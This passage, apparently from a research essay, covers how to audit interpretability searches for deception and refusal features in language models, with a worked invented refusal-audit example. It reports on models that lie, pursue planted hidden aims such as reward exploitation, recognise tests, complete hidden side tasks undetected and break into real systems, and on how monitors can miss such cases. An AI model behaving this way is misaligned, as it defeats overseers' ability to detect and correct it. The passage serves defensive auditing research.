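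Two of the groups already had some of the data needed to estimate what they missed. Prakash and colleagues ran their search with three random seeds at each setting, but kept only the features that all three seeds found. This is a reasonable way to remove false finds, but it discards every singleton and doubleton. Siu and colleagues could also have counted how often each block appeared across their random choices. Each group reused the same prompts across its runs, so any estimate would probably have been too low.

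### Is deception one behavior?

Someone auditing deception first has to settle whether it has one mechanism or several. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares the problem to interrogating people, which works, to the extent it does, because liars tend to be stressed. A model might similarly have some internal activity that accompanies every lie. But by default, the researchers expect simpler kinds of deception to each have their own mechanism. They also point out that even a reliable signal could be a byproduct of deception that plays no part in causing it. An auditor who listed such byproducts would be counting effects of deception rather than parts of its mechanism.

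Most of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize lying from a model's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on short true and false statements and tested on ten sets of more realistic deception in a Gemma model. No single probe covered every type of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets out to test whether detectors need several directions, or nonlinear combinations of features, instead of one direction.

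*Rift* (2026) is the best evidence on the other side. A probe trained on one family of models also detected deception in two other families, in a different prompt format and in other languages. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so to make them comparable, the researchers described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The models in *Rift* were small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and had been instructed to lie. The probes may have detected something common to all instructed lying, such as the model's representation of the instruction, which is absent when a model lies without being told to.

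*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sorts 4,000 lies told by AI agents into five overlapping types. Inventing a policy was common in every subject area, but the frequency of the other types varied widely between areas. Models also differed in which areas they lied in most. One internal mechanism could produce several types of lie, so five types don't imply five mechanisms. It is still worth auditing each type separately, because pooling them could hide a feature that matters only for a rare type, such as lies that protect a hidden goal.

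### What deception audits have covered

Researchers can test an audit by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors, describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise measured whether a team could name the aim, which is much easier than finding every component behind it because a single revealing feature might be enough.

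It isn't clear how well such results carry over to aims that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviors can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model, and that interpretability tools may help less with behaviors that arise naturally.

Developers now use some of these tools before they release a model. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" autoencoder features and other interpretability methods. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one layer of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A one-layer autoencoder can be very useful for spotting signs of deception, but an auditor who used it to count components would miss any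 that the layer doesn't represent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that its monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion." To turn that zero into an upper limit, a reader would need to know how many opportunities for such deception the monitoring covered and how often it would have caught a real case. The detection rate matters a great deal because Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists related limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and that some forms of context-dependent misbehavior may be harder to find than it expects.

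The estimates are much less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. If it deceives people only when it detects no test, the components behind that deception may never become active during the audit. Their capture probability would then be zero. Testing a random sample of the unflagged features wouldn't help, because the auditor would use the same kind of prompts.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that a judge reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that in 43% of them the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it hadn't treated the situation as a test. The other 57% of transcripts aren't necessarily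 free of such awareness, because a low score may just mean that the evidence for it was weak.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good example of how to report an incomplete search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and found three. It later discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts of models with internet access, and these contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

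The overlap formula would estimate that no cases are missing. Four cases are too few to make that estimate reliable, and both searches depended on AI to read the transcripts, so they could have missed the same cases. But Anthropic disclosed what the first search had covered, what it had missed and why, and how much wider the second one was. The first search failed because of what it left out of the pool, and a circuit search can similarly miss a component that no prompt activates.

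Refusal is easier to audit than deception because an auditor can make a model refuse thousands of times in an afternoon. If a model tells a particular lie once in 1,000 opportunities, collecting 5,000 examples of it would take about five million attempts.

### A refusal audit from start to finish

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know how many of the features behind a model's refusals a search has found. They have an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on one layer, and a pool of 5,000 requests for dangerous information. They leave other kinds of refusal, such as declining a task the model can't do, for separate audits because Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

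Before starting, the auditor fixes the definition. A feature counts if replacing its activation with its value on a matched harmless request changes the refusal margin by at least 0.1 logits, in either direction, on average over the pool. The auditor then divides the pool into 20 sets of 250 requests and runs the search once on each. The runs flag 71 features in total. Measuring each of these directly on all 5,000 requests shows that 11 fall below the threshold, which leaves 60:

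| Number of runs that found the feature | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 33 |

With f1 = 18, f2 = 9 and 20 runs, Chao2 (the estimate based on singletons and doubletons) gives

f0 ≥ (19/20) × 18² / (2 × 9) = 17.1

The estimated total is about 77, so the search has found an estimated 78% at most. The 17 missing features are an estimated minimum, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 53. This estimate also depends on retesting to catch false finds. If six of the 18 singletons had been false finds that retesting missed, the correct estimate would be fewer than eight missing features.

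The singletons also show that the search is still finding new features. With 18 singletons in 20 runs, the auditor can expect the next run to add about 0.9 new features on average.

Next, to get an upper limit, the auditor tests 600 randomly chosen features from the 16,324 that aren't on the list, measuring each one's effect directly on 500 requests. One feature passes the threshold. As a check, the auditor runs the same test on the 60 known features, and all of them pass.

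One hit in 600 suggests that the search missed about 27 features, since each feature in the sample stands for about 27 in the whole group. But a single hit is weak evidence. If the search had missed 129 features, a sample of 600 would contain 4.7 of them on average, and one or none about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the search missed no more than about 129. Adding the 60 it found gives a total of at most about 189, so the search found at least about 32% of the features.

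If the direct test had detected only 54 of the 60 known features, the limit would rise to 143 missing features and the guaranteed share would fall to 30%. Even 30% might be too high, because the features the search missed probably have weaker effects than the ones it found.

### Why the range is so wide

The auditor's 78% figure is an estimate that ignores features the search had no chance of finding, while the 32% figure is a 95% limit that includes any of those features the direct test can detect. The two figures are therefore not the ends of one confidence interval.

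Most of the gap comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 272 unlisted features for every listed one. The sample shows that at most about 0.8% of the 16,324 unlisted features belong to the behavior, but that could still be about 130 features, more than twice as many as are on the list.

Running the search again would do little to narrow the range. If 20 more runs found ten more features, the total could still be as high as 189, so the guaranteed share would rise only to 70 of 189, or 37%.

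Testing more of the unlisted features at random would help most. If the auditor tested another 1,800 and they passed at the same rate, the total would be four hits in 2,400. The limit would fall from 129 missing features to about 60, and the guaranteed share would rise to 50%. These extra tests would take 900,000 passes through the model. Testing every remaining feature would take about eight million passes and replace the limits with a complete count under this definition. That may well be worth doing for a model of moderate size.

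A complete count would still leave out backups, which could easily outnumber everything this audit can find if the model resembles the two that Prakash and colleagues studied. The auditor should report any search for backups separately, because that search uses a wider definition of the behavior.

### Wording the result

"We identified 60 features responsible for refusal" would be true and would tell a reader almost nothing about what the search missed. "Our search was 78% complete" would be worse, because it presents an estimated maximum as a finding. A defensible statement could read:

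This audit looked for features that affect whether the model refuses requests for dangerous information. It covered the 16,384 features of one named autoencoder, trained on one layer of one named version of the model. The auditor decided before the search that a feature would count if replacing its activation with its value on a matched harmless request changed the refusal margin by at least 0.1 logits, in either direction, on average over a pool of 5,000 requests. Twenty runs, each on a separate set of 250 requests, found 60 such features. The number of runs that found each one suggests that the search missed at least 17 others (95% interval for this minimum: 6 to 53) and so found at most about 78% of the total. A direct test of 600 randomly chosen features from outside the list found one more. If that test recognizes every feature that meets the definition, then with 95% confidence the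 search missed no more than about 129 features and found at least about 32% of the total. Neither estimate includes features that the autoencoder failed to learn, components that this layer does not represent, or features whose loss another part of the model makes up for. The audit also could not detect features that matter only on requests unlike those in the pool, on too few requests to reach the average threshold, or when the model does not believe that it is being tested. Both estimates describe the number of features, not how much of the model's refusal behavior the 60 features explain.
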